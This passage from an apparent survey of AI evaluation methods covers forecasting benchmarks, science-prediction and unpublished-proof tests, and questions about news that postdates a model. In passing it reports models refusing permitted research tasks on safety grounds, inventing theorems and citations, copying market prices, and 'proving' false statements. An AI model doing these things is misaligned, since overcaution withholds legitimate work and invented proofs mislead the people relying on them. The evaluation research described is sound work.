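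In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system came from the company Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. On market questions alone, Cassi's system was the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. The institute considers this significant because market questions often call for judgement about one-off events, while forecasters can do well on dataset questions by looking up a lot of figures, which suits a machine.

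"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The institute tested whether the data could rule out equal accuracy and found that they could not, with a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for those from xAI and Google DeepMind. These results are compatible with a small real difference in either direction. The institute notes that the margins of error overlap substantially and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. It also warns that the standings may shift as more questions resolve.

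Its most serious caveat is that the superforecasters last answered in 2024, so they and today's systems have faced different questions. The institute adjusts scores for question difficulty to make them comparable, but concedes that this extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. It promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but appears to have published no results from one by early December. On 19 November, after talking to people at the institute, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats top humans at traditional forecasting questions. For ForecastBench, he still cited the July announcement.

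### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and businesses, disputes the finding. It has a commercial interest in doing so, but several of its objections concern facts that the institute doesn't deny.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that steadily improving AI systems are still being compared with human forecasts from July 2024. It says those forecasts don't show superforecasters at their best, because they worked largely alone and hardly updated their predictions. The company points to randomised trials in which teams of forecasters consistently beat individuals. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, published in April, says the superforecasters had to answer many questions under severe time pressure. By the company's account, about eight of them worked on each question, whereas it would assign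 at least 16 to even a basic job for a client.

These conditions probably lowered the human scores, though nobody has measured by how much. The Metaculus comparison avoids both problems because its professionals answer the same questions as the bots in the same few days and can talk to each other. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus in its own favour, since the professionals had until then led "by a large margin". The spring and summer results, which Metaculus published in September and December, show that this lead has almost disappeared. The Metaculus professionals are a different group from Good Judgment's superforecasters, and 99 questions a season is not many, but outdated human forecasts can't explain why the lead shrank.

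Good Judgment also objects to the questions. Two of the institute's examples of market questions were whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A sports database and a temperature record can settle these, so the company regards them as effectively dataset questions. ForecastBench's questions are all yes-or-no, while the company's clients usually want a range of possible outcomes and the reasoning behind it. The dataset questions were new to the superforecasters in 2024, but developers now know their templates and sources.

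The concern about training for the test is fair, but the dates of the questions limit how much such training can help. A developer can train a system to forecast share prices from the same source that ForecastBench uses, and the system may get better at that narrow task, but next month's prices still aren't in the training data. The institute plans to update its dataset questions and add questions that ask for a range of values. Good Judgment wants a standing competition in which people and machines both keep updating their forecasts, because it thinks the results of another single round with superforecasters would also go out of date.

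### Copying the crowd

A system can score well on a market question by repeating the market's price instead of forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did almost exactly this when its prompt included market forecasts. The model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's. They matched the market exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and the median difference was half a percentage point.

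When a model copies its probability from a prediction market, its score measures the accuracy of the people who trade there, so it is almost useless as a check on the model's own judgement. The copied probability may still satisfy someone who only wants a good forecast. Copying it doesn't leak the outcome, since the traders don't know the outcome either.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis by a pseudonymous forum writer with published code, shows how much seeing the market price improves models' forecasts. ForecastBench runs its own baseline models twice on the same questions, with and without the price in the prompt. Its scale gives 50 points for always answering 50% and 100 for perfect foresight. On market questions, the models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models' changes to it made the forecasts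 less accurate overall.

The superforecasters also saw market prices in 2024. One wrote in a rationale that "the current market price of 36% is about right". The comparison with them is fair in that respect, but it doesn't show how well either side forecasts without market prices.

One way to stop bots from copying human forecasts is to hide them, as Metaculus does with its professionals' forecasts. A bot that does as well as the professionals therefore didn't do so by copying them, but it may still have seen other forecasts. Some tournament questions also appear on the main Metaculus site, and a bot with a search tool may find a prediction market on the same event. These sources could partly explain the bots' recent near-tie with the professionals.

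The alternative is to let everyone see the crowd's forecast and give credit only for improving on it. Suppose the market gives an event a 30% chance and the event doesn't happen. The market's Brier score is 0.09. A model that repeats 30% also scores 0.09, so its edge over the crowd is zero. A model that forecasts 20% scores 0.04 and has an edge of 0.05. If the event does happen, the 20% forecast scores 0.64 and the market scores 0.49, so the model's edge is −0.15.

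ForecastBench's tournament board measures the difficulty of market questions by the market's error, so its data can be used to calculate each entry's edge over the market. Dominus did this for 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions each, and 442 did significantly worse than the market. Among so many entries, a few would look good by luck, and after a correction for this, none did demonstrably better. The two that came closest were Cassi's system, with an edge of 0.022, and the superforecasters' median, with 0.017. Each would be significant if tested alone, and Dominus argues that this is the fair test because others had singled out both entries before the analysis began.

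The edge also has limitations. ForecastBench gives forecasters a price that is ten days old by the deadline but compares their forecasts with the price on the deadline day, which is more accurate. A system that copies the old price therefore gets an edge slightly below zero, while one that looks up the current price gets zero. A forecaster who works independently and is exactly as good as the market gets the same edge as the system that looks up the current price. Half of the market questions also have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which leaves little room to improve on the crowd.

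Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test that illustrates the difference between matching a crowd's forecasts and improving on them. The newspaper backtested an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards, with controls on the model's knowledge cutoff. The system did about as well as the market, and in its rationale for the April 2026 meeting it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". According to Good Judgment, superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 cut, for example, they held their forecast at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. However, there are only about eight rate decisions a year, and Good Judgment is describing its own record.

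### Wrong and annulled resolutions

The people and programs that resolve questions make mistakes, and some questions turn out to have no answer under their own rules, but everything so far has assumed that the recorded outcome is right. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) measured how often these problems occur in a system where language models both write and resolve the questions.

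The system, built by FutureSearch, starts from 2,500 short texts, mostly news articles. A model with web access drafts questions from each text. Without web access, models had proposed questions that only looked sensible, such as whether a space mission would launch by the end of 2025 when its organisers had already moved it to 2026. Another model adds precise rules, and further models check whether each question is worth asking, whether its wording is unambiguous and whether a program could later find the answer. Only questions with the top mark on all three checks are kept. This filter and the removal of duplicates reduced 14,073 drafts to 1,499.

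The questions covered events between mid-October and the end of December 2025, and the system resolved them in January. Three copies of an AI agent based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer. They disagreed on 131 questions, which went to a fourth agent based on Claude Opus 4.5. The system resolved 436 questions as Yes and 1,058 as No, and annulled five.

All five annulments came from the Claude agent. The Gemini agents would not have annulled any questions, because they tended to accept search engine snippets without checking whether the rules allowed that source. A resolver that does this gives every question an answer, even those that should be annulled.

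An expert forecaster then resolved a random sample of 100 questions by hand, taking an average of 13 minutes each. The system had resolved four of them incorrectly. It had recorded one Yes as No and one No as Yes, and it had settled two questions that it should have annulled. Three of the 100 questions needed to be annulled. For one, a US government shutdown had stopped the data from being collected, which careful wording could not have prevented. For the other two, the source named in the rules didn't publish the figure the question asked for.

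From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of the system's questions need annulment and that the resolver is wrong about 5% of the time. They compare the 4% with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus, where people write the questions, and conclude that the automated system matches or exceeds human quality. The sample is too small to show that it does better, because the uncertainty range for the 4% is 1.1% to 8.4%, which includes Metaculus's 8%. A low annulment rate can also mean that a resolver settles doubtful questions too readily. In the Spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus annulled 30 of 327 questions, or 9%.

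Outside experts also read 149 of the generated questions without knowing the outcomes and rejected 12 (8%) as ambiguous or otherwise unlikely to resolve successfully. That is about twice the estimated annulment rate. Some faults that a careful reader notices never matter, because the rules happen to cover what occurs.

A wrong resolution does the most harm to a confident forecaster who was right. A forecast of 95% for something that happened should get a Brier score of 0.0025, but it gets 0.9025 if the resolver records No. If this happened on two questions in every hundred, the forecaster's average score would worsen by 0.018. On the 1,499 questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134 and GPT-5 scored 0.149, a difference of only 0.015. Wrong resolutions affect rankings less than these figures suggest, because each one usually worsens the scores of all the good forecasters at once.

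Wrongly recorded outcomes do more damage when a tester uses them to find out whether people approve wrong answers. Suppose raters approve 1,000 yes-or-no answers, of which 900 are correct, and the resolver records the wrong outcome for 2% of the questions. Then 18 correct answers will look wrong and two wrong answers will look correct. The tester will count 116 apparent mistakes by the raters, but 18 of them, or about one in six, will be errors in the answer key. At 13 minutes each, checking all 116 would take about 25 hours.

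## Newly published results and solutions their authors held back

A tester can avoid most of the wait for an outcome by asking about an existing but unpublished result, such as a chemist's finished experiment or a proof a mathematician is keeping for a later paper. Search tools can't find such an answer either.

Biologists have tested predictions this way since 1994, when they began a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, and working out one shape can take a laboratory months or years. Every two years, laboratories that have solved a protein's structure, or are about to, give the organisers its amino acid sequence. Teams submit predicted shapes before the laboratories publish theirs, and assessors measure how closely the two match. In 2020 the predictions of DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 matched so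 well that the organisers considered the problem of predicting a single protein's shape largely solved. The result was convincing because neither the program nor its developers could have seen the structures.

### Predicting laboratory results

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can predict the outcomes of experiments whose results were already published. Specialists drew 405 tasks from physics, chemistry and biology papers published after 31 March 2025. Each task describes an experiment and what the researchers measured, and the model has to predict the outcome. About 40% of the tasks are multiple-choice, and 28% require a number that falls within a range allowing for measurement error. The other 32% require a short written answer, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro marked against a checklist written by experts. The models had no search tool, since they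 could have used one to look up the papers.

The 15 models got between 14% and 26% of the tasks right, and human experts, each working in their own subfield, got about 20%. Both results are poor, since random guessing on the multiple-choice questions, which have three or four options, would by itself give a total score of 10% to 13%.

The experts were much better than the models at recognising which questions they could answer. Both groups rated each question from 1 to 5 for how feasible it was to predict the outcome without running the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated 1 and about 80% of the time on those they rated 5. Their overall accuracy was 20%, so they can have rated at most about a quarter of the questions 5. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. Their accuracy rose with the experts' ratings, however, so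 some questions were easier for the models, but their own ratings didn't identify which. The experts' ratings were therefore a better guide to whether to trust a model's prediction than the model's own.

The papers' dates don't rule out leakage from pre-training for most of the 15 models, although Sehwag and colleagues write that they do. Only four of the models were certainly out by 31 March 2025: OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek v3 and two Llama models from Meta. Google had released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro a few days earlier, but the stable version came in June. Four more models followed in April, and the remaining six came out between August and December. An early knowledge cutoff still offers reasonable protection for some of these later models. But Anthropic and OpenAI state that the training data of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 runs to July or August 2025, months after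 the first of the papers could have appeared.

The main finding still holds, because leakage raises scores and these scores are low. If the newer models did remember some of the papers, their ability to predict was even worse than the scores suggest. The claim that some models beat the experts is less certain, and so is any comparison between an older model and a newer one. To rule out leakage, a tester would have to score each model only on papers that came out after its release, which for GPT-5.2 means after mid-December 2025.

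Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the models more help in *Science Prediction Universe*. Each model worked as an agent for up to eight hours, with web access, a graphics processor and the ability to install any software. It had to rank a set of experiments by their measured results. One task was to rank 13 versions of a copper-catalysed reaction, differing only in one additive, by yield. The score is a rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect order and random orders average 0. A program compares the ranking with the measurements, so no judge has to interpret the answer.

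The benchmark has 100 public tasks, based on 85 papers from January 2025 to August 2026. One of the twelve models, Claude Fable 5.1, came out on 1 September 2026, after all the papers had been published. Its training data could have included some of them, and any of the agents could have found them online. Tu and colleagues therefore removed identifying details from the tasks, forbade the agents to look for the original studies, routed their web access through a monitored service and told them to stop if they came across a result. Agents that came across identifying details of the source study did not score detectably higher. This suggests that web searches did little to inflate scores, but it doesn't show whether a model's training data had included the papers.

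Average scores on the public tasks ranged from 0.227 to 0.478. Tu and colleagues chose most of these tasks partly for their difficulty, which they judged mainly from trial runs by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The scores may therefore not be typical of laboratory work in general. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 refused most of their tasks on safety grounds, and their averages come from fewer tasks than those of the other models.

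The other 16 tasks come from experiments that partner laboratories have never published, and were chosen without regard to any model's score. Twelve of the thirteen configurations (GPT-6 Astra ran at two effort levels) ranked these experiments significantly better than chance, which memory of the results can't explain. But the sample is narrow, since half the tasks come from one project on antibody fragments that bind the coronavirus spike protein. Two others involve solutions of a common battery salt in different solvents. Chemists have long measured similar solutions, so an agent might know or find comparable figures even though these are unpublished.

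A laboratory's private measurements stay out of later models' training data as long as nobody releases them, so they can be reused for longer than forecasting questions, whose outcomes become public. But outsiders can't check the answers.

The agents' rankings also correlated more strongly with one another (0.52 on average) than with the measurements (0.33 on average). Without the measurements, someone might have taken the agreement among a dozen models as a sign that they were right, but it came partly from shared mistaken assumptions.

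### First Proof

In research mathematics, the answer is often a proof several pages long. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on problems that its contributors have solved but not published. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026, *First Proof*) posted the first batch, ten questions from their own research, with encrypted solutions in early February 2026 and released the key on 13 February. Encryption kept the solutions from the models and stopped the mathematicians from changing them after seeing the models' attempts.

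That batch was an informal trial. Anyone could take part, nobody checked how much human help the systems received, and the organisers did not grade the attempts. OpenAI tried an internal model on all ten problems and noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

The organisers took control of the whole process for the second batch, which Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe in *First Proof Second Batch*. Contributors supplied ten new problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages. Between 28 May and 1 June the organisers ran four systems on their own cloud account. Each system had 24 hours and received no human input after the start. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, queried once per problem. University teams built the other three, which were harnesses (software that calls a model many times to plan, write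 and check a solution).

The systems produced 39 of the 40 possible submissions. Repeated errors at OpenAI's servers left a harness called ProofCouncil without an answer to the sixth problem. Thirty specialists graded the submissions, with two or three referees for each, without knowing which system had written them. The referees chose from four verdicts like those at a mathematics journal: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and rejection. The first two counted as a pass. A proof with a mathematical gap could still pass if the referee was confident that a specialist could fix it without anyone needing to check the repair.

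Seventeen of the 39 submissions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, points out that seven is the combined total for all four systems. The best single system solved six.

The third batch followed the same pattern in October, with five systems, ten more problems and proofs of up to twelve pages. Its thirty referees scored each submission for correctness on a scale from −1 to 1, and 0.5 or more counted as correct. A system that submitted nothing got 0, which for the first time could be better than the score for a bad proof. The table gives the results for both batches.

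| Batch | System | Main underlying model | Problems passed, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 |
| Second | UCLA Moonshot | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 |
| Second | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 |
| Second | Princeton Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 |
| Third | ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| Third | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| Third | MerLean | GPT-6 Astra | 4 |
| Third | Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
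| Third | Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Both the problems and the grading changed between batches, so the rise from six to nine doesn't precisely measure ProofCouncil's progress. But each problem in the third batch was solved by at least one system, while the second batch had three problems that none of the four systems solved. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports from the official results that Siege, a system from Anthropic, declined to answer five problems. Three of its five submissions were correct, so a proof from Siege was more likely to be correct than its total of three out of ten suggests.

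The harnesses were expensive. First Proof (2026) reports that in the third batch, ProofCouncil cost $1,888, while querying GPT-6 Astra once per problem cost $36. Harnesses also didn't always improve results. MerLean called GPT-6 Astra but solved fewer problems than the model did alone, though with ten problems, some of that difference may be chance.

These tests meet the post-release condition because the models were already public when the organisers ran them, and the solutions appeared about two weeks later. Three of the third batch's systems could search the web, as mathematicians do, because the solutions weren't online yet.

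### Proofs need expert readers

The second batch's referees repeatedly found that the AI solutions worked through routine steps in meticulous detail but passed quickly over the hardest ones. Some justified a key claim by citing "standard arguments", and others cited papers that don't contain the claimed result. A reader who checked only the easy steps would approve such a proof.

On the fourth problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem from an earlier paper by the problem's author and deduced the answer from it in a few lines. The paper contains no such theorem, and the one the model invented was essentially the statement it had to prove. Its solution to the fifth problem, on an equation driven by random noise, was presented as complete but misquoted a known result, stating that a property holds everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere. The whole difficulty of the problem lay in that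 difference, and Abouzaid and colleagues say a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate. Its attempt at the eighth problem was easy to read but had one vague paragraph where the main argument should have been.

First Proof's problems are new to the models, but grading the answers still depends on human judges. A proof's validity is not a matter of opinion, but someone has to read the proof to check it, and only a few dozen people may be qualified to do so for these problems. The judges also have to use discretion. The referees of ProofCouncil's solution to the eighth problem debated whether a major gap called for rejection or major revisions, and spent a long time trying to fill it themselves.

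The third problem was to find the probabilities *p* for which a certain inequality holds for every weighted sum of coin tosses. Nobody knows the complete answer. The contributors had proved the inequality for values of *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶ by using a connection to another conjecture, and they considered this connection the main idea. ProofCouncil missed it, but proved the inequality for other values, such as one divided by any whole number, and found counterexamples for most values above a third. All three referees recommended minor revisions, so the solution passed, but a grader who compared it only with the contributors' answer might have failed it.

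When experts are no longer available to grade, comparing a system's answers with the published ones is usually the only check left. The developers of the Ansatz system later ran it on the third batch's problems and had a second language model grade the results against the published answers. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* warns that these grades cover only the final statements, not the proofs. A system could therefore get full marks for stating the right theorem with a worthless proof.

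### Contest problems and mechanical checks

A program can mark a problem whose answer is a number. New contests supply such problems every year, and the benchmark MathArena, run from ETH Zurich, collects them. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 97% of the questions correctly on two of that year's American secondary-school contests. At that level a contest no longer distinguishes between the best models. Both contests took place in February and GPT-5.5 came out in April, so only its training cutoff could have kept the answers out of its weights.

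MathArena had a firmer guarantee for the 2025 Putnam competition, an undergraduate contest whose answers are proofs. It ran the models available at the time and sent their solutions to the official jury. A system based on a DeepSeek model scored 86%, which would have placed it among the top three human contestants.

LiveCodeBench collects new programming problems from contest sites such as LeetCode and AtCoder and runs the model's code against tests. It records when each problem appeared, so a tester can choose only problems newer than the model. In 2024 its developers found that an early DeepSeek coding model did far worse on LeetCode problems published after about August 2023 than on older ones, a sign that it had trained on the older problems.

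MathArena uses new research papers to get harder questions with short answers. A language model drafts a question from a paper's abstract, and a person reviews it. GPT-5.5 answered 74% of 103 such questions correctly. The answers are easy to mark, but a model may guess the correct formula from a pattern without being able to prove it.

Formal proofs remove this weakness. The model writes its proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the ones before. A person only has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original question, and MathArena has an expert do this for each problem. MathArena tested GPT-5.5 this way on 41 statements from papers from March and April 2026, and the model proved only 17% of them.

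*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that on 6 October OpenAI released solutions or partial solutions to 372 open problems, 42% of them with a complete Lean proof. A model can't have seen the answer to an open problem, because nobody has it. A Lean proof can show that a solution is correct without a panel of referees, once a mathematician has checked that the formal statement matches the problem. Leech and colleagues, writing four days after the release, noted that this check still had to be done for OpenAI's proofs. Open problems are less useful for measuring how often a model is right, because a tester can't tell whether an unsolved one was too hard for the model or has no solution of the kind requested.

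MathArena also tests whether models will "prove" something false. It takes a statement from a new abstract, changes it so that it contradicts the paper, and asks the model for a proof. The model passes if it objects or says that it can't find a proof. GPT-5.5 passed 72% of the time, GPT-5.4 38% and Claude Opus 4.6 less than 5%. A language model grades the answers, which takes little mathematical judgement because it only has to recognise whether an answer claims to be a proof.

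### Leaks and close precedents

Parts of an unpublished answer may already be available. Before the first batch of First Proof, the mathematician Martin Hairer had put a brief sketch of the proof for his question on his homepage. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro found the sketch and wrongly cited it as a detailed proof. Two other questions in that batch were closely related to published work. One was a variant of a theorem that its contributor had published in 2024. For the other, the model gave a better solution than the contributor's own, and she then found the main idea of that solution in a 2016 paper. In the comments published with their solutions, Abouzaid and colleagues report that these were the two questions on which the organisers' own trial runs produced an essentially correct answer.

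In a clearer case from the second batch, Richard Schwartz, who had recently solved an old problem about the shortest strip of paper that can form a Möbius band, contributed a related problem about a different class of surfaces. He worded it so that no system could simply apply his published theorem. He wrote in advance that a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof could solve the problem fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't might work for years. Three of the four systems solved it, all by translating his earlier proof. Two of them reused his labels for the parts of the diagram without citing the paper. The organisers commented in their report that a human submission like this would have been flagged for plagiarism.

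The solutions were nevertheless correct, which is enough for someone who wants to know only whether a model's answer is right. The method's origin matters when a tester uses the score to predict how the model will do on other problems, because a high pass rate on questions with close precedents may not carry over to questions without them. Some successes had no such precedent. ProofCouncil's solution to the fifth problem used a different approach from the contributors' proof, established a somewhat stronger intermediate result and impressed all three referees.

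The organisers try candidate problems on existing models to find precedents in advance. They dropped two problems from the second batch as a result, one because it reduced immediately to a known result and the other because a model found a paper from which the answer followed quickly. The trials also carry a risk, because they send unpublished questions to the companies whose models are being tested. For the first batch, Google kept the queries for three days and OpenAI kept them for 30 days. For the second, the organisers used only models available under an agreement that the provider would store nothing, which excluded ChatGPT 5.5 Pro.

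Trying problems on models beforehand also makes a test harder than the work it represents. The trial models solved none of the second batch's ten problems in 30 minutes. The pass rates therefore apply to problems that several strong models had already failed to solve, and the systems might have done better on an ordinary selection of unpublished lemmas.

### When the published result is wrong

All these tests mark a model wrong when it disagrees with the researchers, but researchers make mistakes too. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) collects 100 mathematics papers containing 109 errors that their authors later corrected. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a set of 200 preprints, mostly in numerical analysis, with 717 known problems. In one preprint, the researchers simulated a quantity that can never be negative with a random process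 that has an even chance of being below zero at any given moment.

Neither collection shows how common errors are, because the papers were chosen for having them. They do show that a new result can be public for some time before anyone corrects it, and a test built from new papers uses them during that period. Almost a third of the 717 problems were overclaims, statements that go further than the paper's evidence, and a question drawn from an abstract could repeat one. MathArena's altered statements are sure to be false only if the originals are true. If the original is wrong, the altered version may be correct, and a model that proves it will fail the test.

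A laboratory result can be honestly reported and still fail to recur. Tu and colleagues tried to limit this problem by using papers from Nature's family of journals, favouring research groups with a track record in the method, and leaving out comparisons with nearly identical measured values. For their private tasks, the laboratories repeated the measurements. Some noise will remain, so even a model that understood the chemistry perfectly would probably score somewhat below 1.

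First Proof had one expert check each contributor's solution before the second batch, and some contributors revised theirs as a result. The AI submissions provided a further check. All four systems answered the seventh problem with a counterexample, as its contributors had. If a system had produced a convincing proof of the opposite answer, the referees could have compared the two arguments and found the faulty step. When a model's prediction contradicts a measured yield, however, rereading the paper may not reveal which is wrong, and someone may have to repeat the experiment.

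## Facts that became true or known after release

A tester can also wait until an event is over and then ask a model released earlier what happened. Such questions are easy to write and mark because news reports already contain the answer. But what they test depends on whether the model can search the web. A model with search has to find a report of the event and read it correctly, while a model without it can only infer the answer, guess or admit that it doesn't know.

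In June 2022 floods closed Yellowstone National Park. That week Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *RealTime QA*, asked a version of GPT-3 from before the floods which national park had evacuated visitors after historic rainfall. Without search, the model answered Yosemite. When the prompt included the opening paragraphs of five articles from a Google search, it answered Yellowstone. The table shows how a tester should mark these replies and two others the model might have given.

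| Reply | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Yellowstone | Correct, but only by inference or luck | Correct |
| Yosemite | Wrong, and invented | Wrong, because of a poor search or careless reading |
| "I don't know" | The right reply for a model with no evidence | A miss if the articles contain the answer, otherwise the right reply |
| "No park has flooded" | Wrong, and the model had no way of knowing | Wrong |

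If a tester records only right and wrong answers, a wrong guess and "I don't know" both score zero, so a model loses nothing by guessing. It is better to count admissions of ignorance separately.

Specific details are especially useful for detecting made-up answers when a model can't search. Suppose a model describing a flood that happened after its training gives the date of the evacuation and the number of visitors. It couldn't have remembered these details, so it must have made them up unless the prompt supplied them. If a model regularly gets such details right, the tester should look for a leak.

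### What search adds

RealTime QA posted about 30 multiple-choice questions every Saturday, taken from the weekly news quizzes of CNN, USA Today and The Week. On the 1,470 questions from the first year, GPT-3 chose the right option 45% of the time without search and 67% with it. When it had to answer without options, the figures were 15% and 35%. The researchers, using Google, got 97% of a sample of 300 multiple-choice questions right.

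Most of GPT-3's mistakes with search came from poor search results. In the first six weeks, 34% of its free-form answers were wrong because the retrieved articles didn't contain the answer, and 13% because it misread them. One question from July 2022 asked which head of state had announced his resignation that week. The expected answer was Boris Johnson (a head of government), but the search returned old articles about Andrew Cuomo, who had resigned as governor of New York a year earlier. GPT-3 answered Cuomo, even though the prompt gave the date of every article.

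Newer models use search much better. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) tested nine models with and without search on 200 questions about events in November and December 2025. With up to five searches and five page visits per question, the accuracy of DeepSeek V3.2 in its reasoning mode rose from 10% to 84.5%, and that of GPT-5.2 rose from 21.5% to 74%. GPT-OSS-120B rose only from 10% to 27%.

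These scores depend heavily on the software used with the model. GPT-5.2 scored 90% with OpenAI's search service, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 82% to 40% when it used Anthropic's. Kimi K2 Thinking issued its search commands in the wrong format on 44% of the questions, so its score of 48% is a poor measure of how well it reads the news.

Without search, the nine models answered between 3.5% and 21.5% of the questions correctly. Zhang and colleagues examined some of these correct answers and found that the models had reached them by reasoning. For example, several models correctly named the CIA as the US agency that had attacked a dock in Venezuela, presumably because it has a long history of covert operations abroad. However, GPT-5.2 came out in mid-December 2025, so its stated cutoff is the only evidence that it didn't answer the earlier questions from memory.

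### Building and refreshing the questions

RealTime QA depended on researchers collecting quizzes by hand every week, and its dataset ends in January 2024. *NeoQA* (2025) extended it to September 2024 with 660 questions from archived quizzes. The models it tested scored steadily lower on later questions. *NeoQA* attributes this mainly to the models' outdated knowledge, but notes that the questions may also have changed.

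Language models write the questions in Daily Oracle, the dataset described in *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024). A program picks six news articles a day, and a language model writes up to four questions about each. Each question is worded as a forecast that resolves on the article's publication date. Another step scores the questions on seven criteria, including whether anyone could have answered them before the article appeared. This produced 31,510 questions for 2020 to 2024. Over that period, models' accuracy fell by an average of about 22% on yes-or-no questions and 11% on multiple-choice ones, and it still declined when they could read recent news. The question about a body in a Detroit trash can comes from this dataset, so part of a model's score may reflect patterns in the wording.

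LiveNewsBench makes its questions harder by requiring facts from more than one article. A program starts from Wikipedia's list of current events and collects reports from about 100 news outlets. GPT-5.1 then writes a question and answer, answers the question again from the same articles, and drops it if the two answers differ. A human reviewer then rejected about 15% of the remaining questions. The first release cost about $700 to make, and Zhang and colleagues plan to update the benchmark every quarter.

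LiveBench, which covers mathematics, coding, reasoning and language tasks, replaces about a sixth of its questions at each update. This keeps most of the test the same between versions, but a complete turnover takes about six updates. For a model released shortly before an update, at most the newest sixth of the questions can be guaranteed unseen. In a set of 900 questions that would be 150, few enough that chance could move a score by about eight percentage points either way. A tester who relies on the release date to ensure that a model has not seen the questions should therefore report results on the new ones separately.

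### Invented answers about later events

How often a model invents an answer depends on the model and on how the tester asks. Pęzik and colleagues told every model not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if it didn't know. For events after a model's last drop in accuracy, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer 99% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 95% and Grok 4 77%. GPT-OSS-120B declined 32% of the time and the small Gemma 3 4B 13%. Gemma's responses in that period, including refusals, averaged 0.14 out of 2, so most of the answers it gave were wrong.

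A model that refuses a question may still know the answer. Developers can train a model to refuse questions about events after a certain date, even if its training data included later text. Some models also refuse too often. *TiEBe* (2025), which tests recall of notable events, found that most models refused more questions about 2023 to 2025, but the Brazilian model Sabiá-3 refused unusually often even for events before its stated cutoff.

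Models admit ignorance less often when nothing in the question suggests that it concerns something recent. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, wrote 300 questions about additions to the video game Minecraft and removed any that contained a year or a word such as "new". One asked how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is 4, but the game's wiki had no page on the item until July 2025. Three models replied in different ways:

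- Llama 3.3 70B, without any documents, stated that the armour provides 8 points.
- Qwen3 32B, with passages from a March 2025 copy of the wiki, replied that the item doesn't exist and so provides 0 points. It then suggested golden horse armour.
- Gemma 4 31B, with the same copy of the wiki, replied that the passages listed only four other materials and did not contain the answer.

Only Gemma's reply counts as an admission of ignorance. Qwen's denial would have been true in March 2025, but a model's information has an end date, so something missing from it may exist now.

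Without documents, the 27 models admitted ignorance on an average of 17% of the questions, denied that the item or feature existed on 32%, and attempted an answer on about half. Admissions rose to 56% when the models were given five passages from the old wiki, which couldn't contain the answer. Seeing closely related information apparently made it easier to notice that the fact was missing. Letting the models request more passages reduced admissions to 46%. Thirteen of the models could run both with and without a reasoning step. When they had no documents, reasoning significantly lowered admissions in 8 of them and significantly raised them in none.

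These rates are much worse than most in Pęzik and colleagues' test, but the two tests aren't directly comparable. The *DeclineCraft* prompt didn't warn models that the game might contain newer items, and Thakur and colleagues didn't test any of the strongest models of late 2026.

GPT-OSS-120B, whose stated cutoff is earlier than any of the new pages, scored about 20% without documents. Thakur and colleagues attribute this to correct guesses from older rules, much as a player might assume that new copper tools accept an enchantment that iron tools already accept. Several other models were released after some of the new pages, but no model without a published cutoff scored higher than GPT-OSS-120B, so there was no sign that these models had memorised the answers.

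A test with only unanswerable questions would give full marks to a model that always declines. *DeclineCraft* therefore includes 700 questions that the old wiki does answer. Further training to admit ignorance raised one small model's admission rate from 36% to 89% when it had wiki passages, but it then attempted only 44% of the answerable questions.

### Recent questions about old facts

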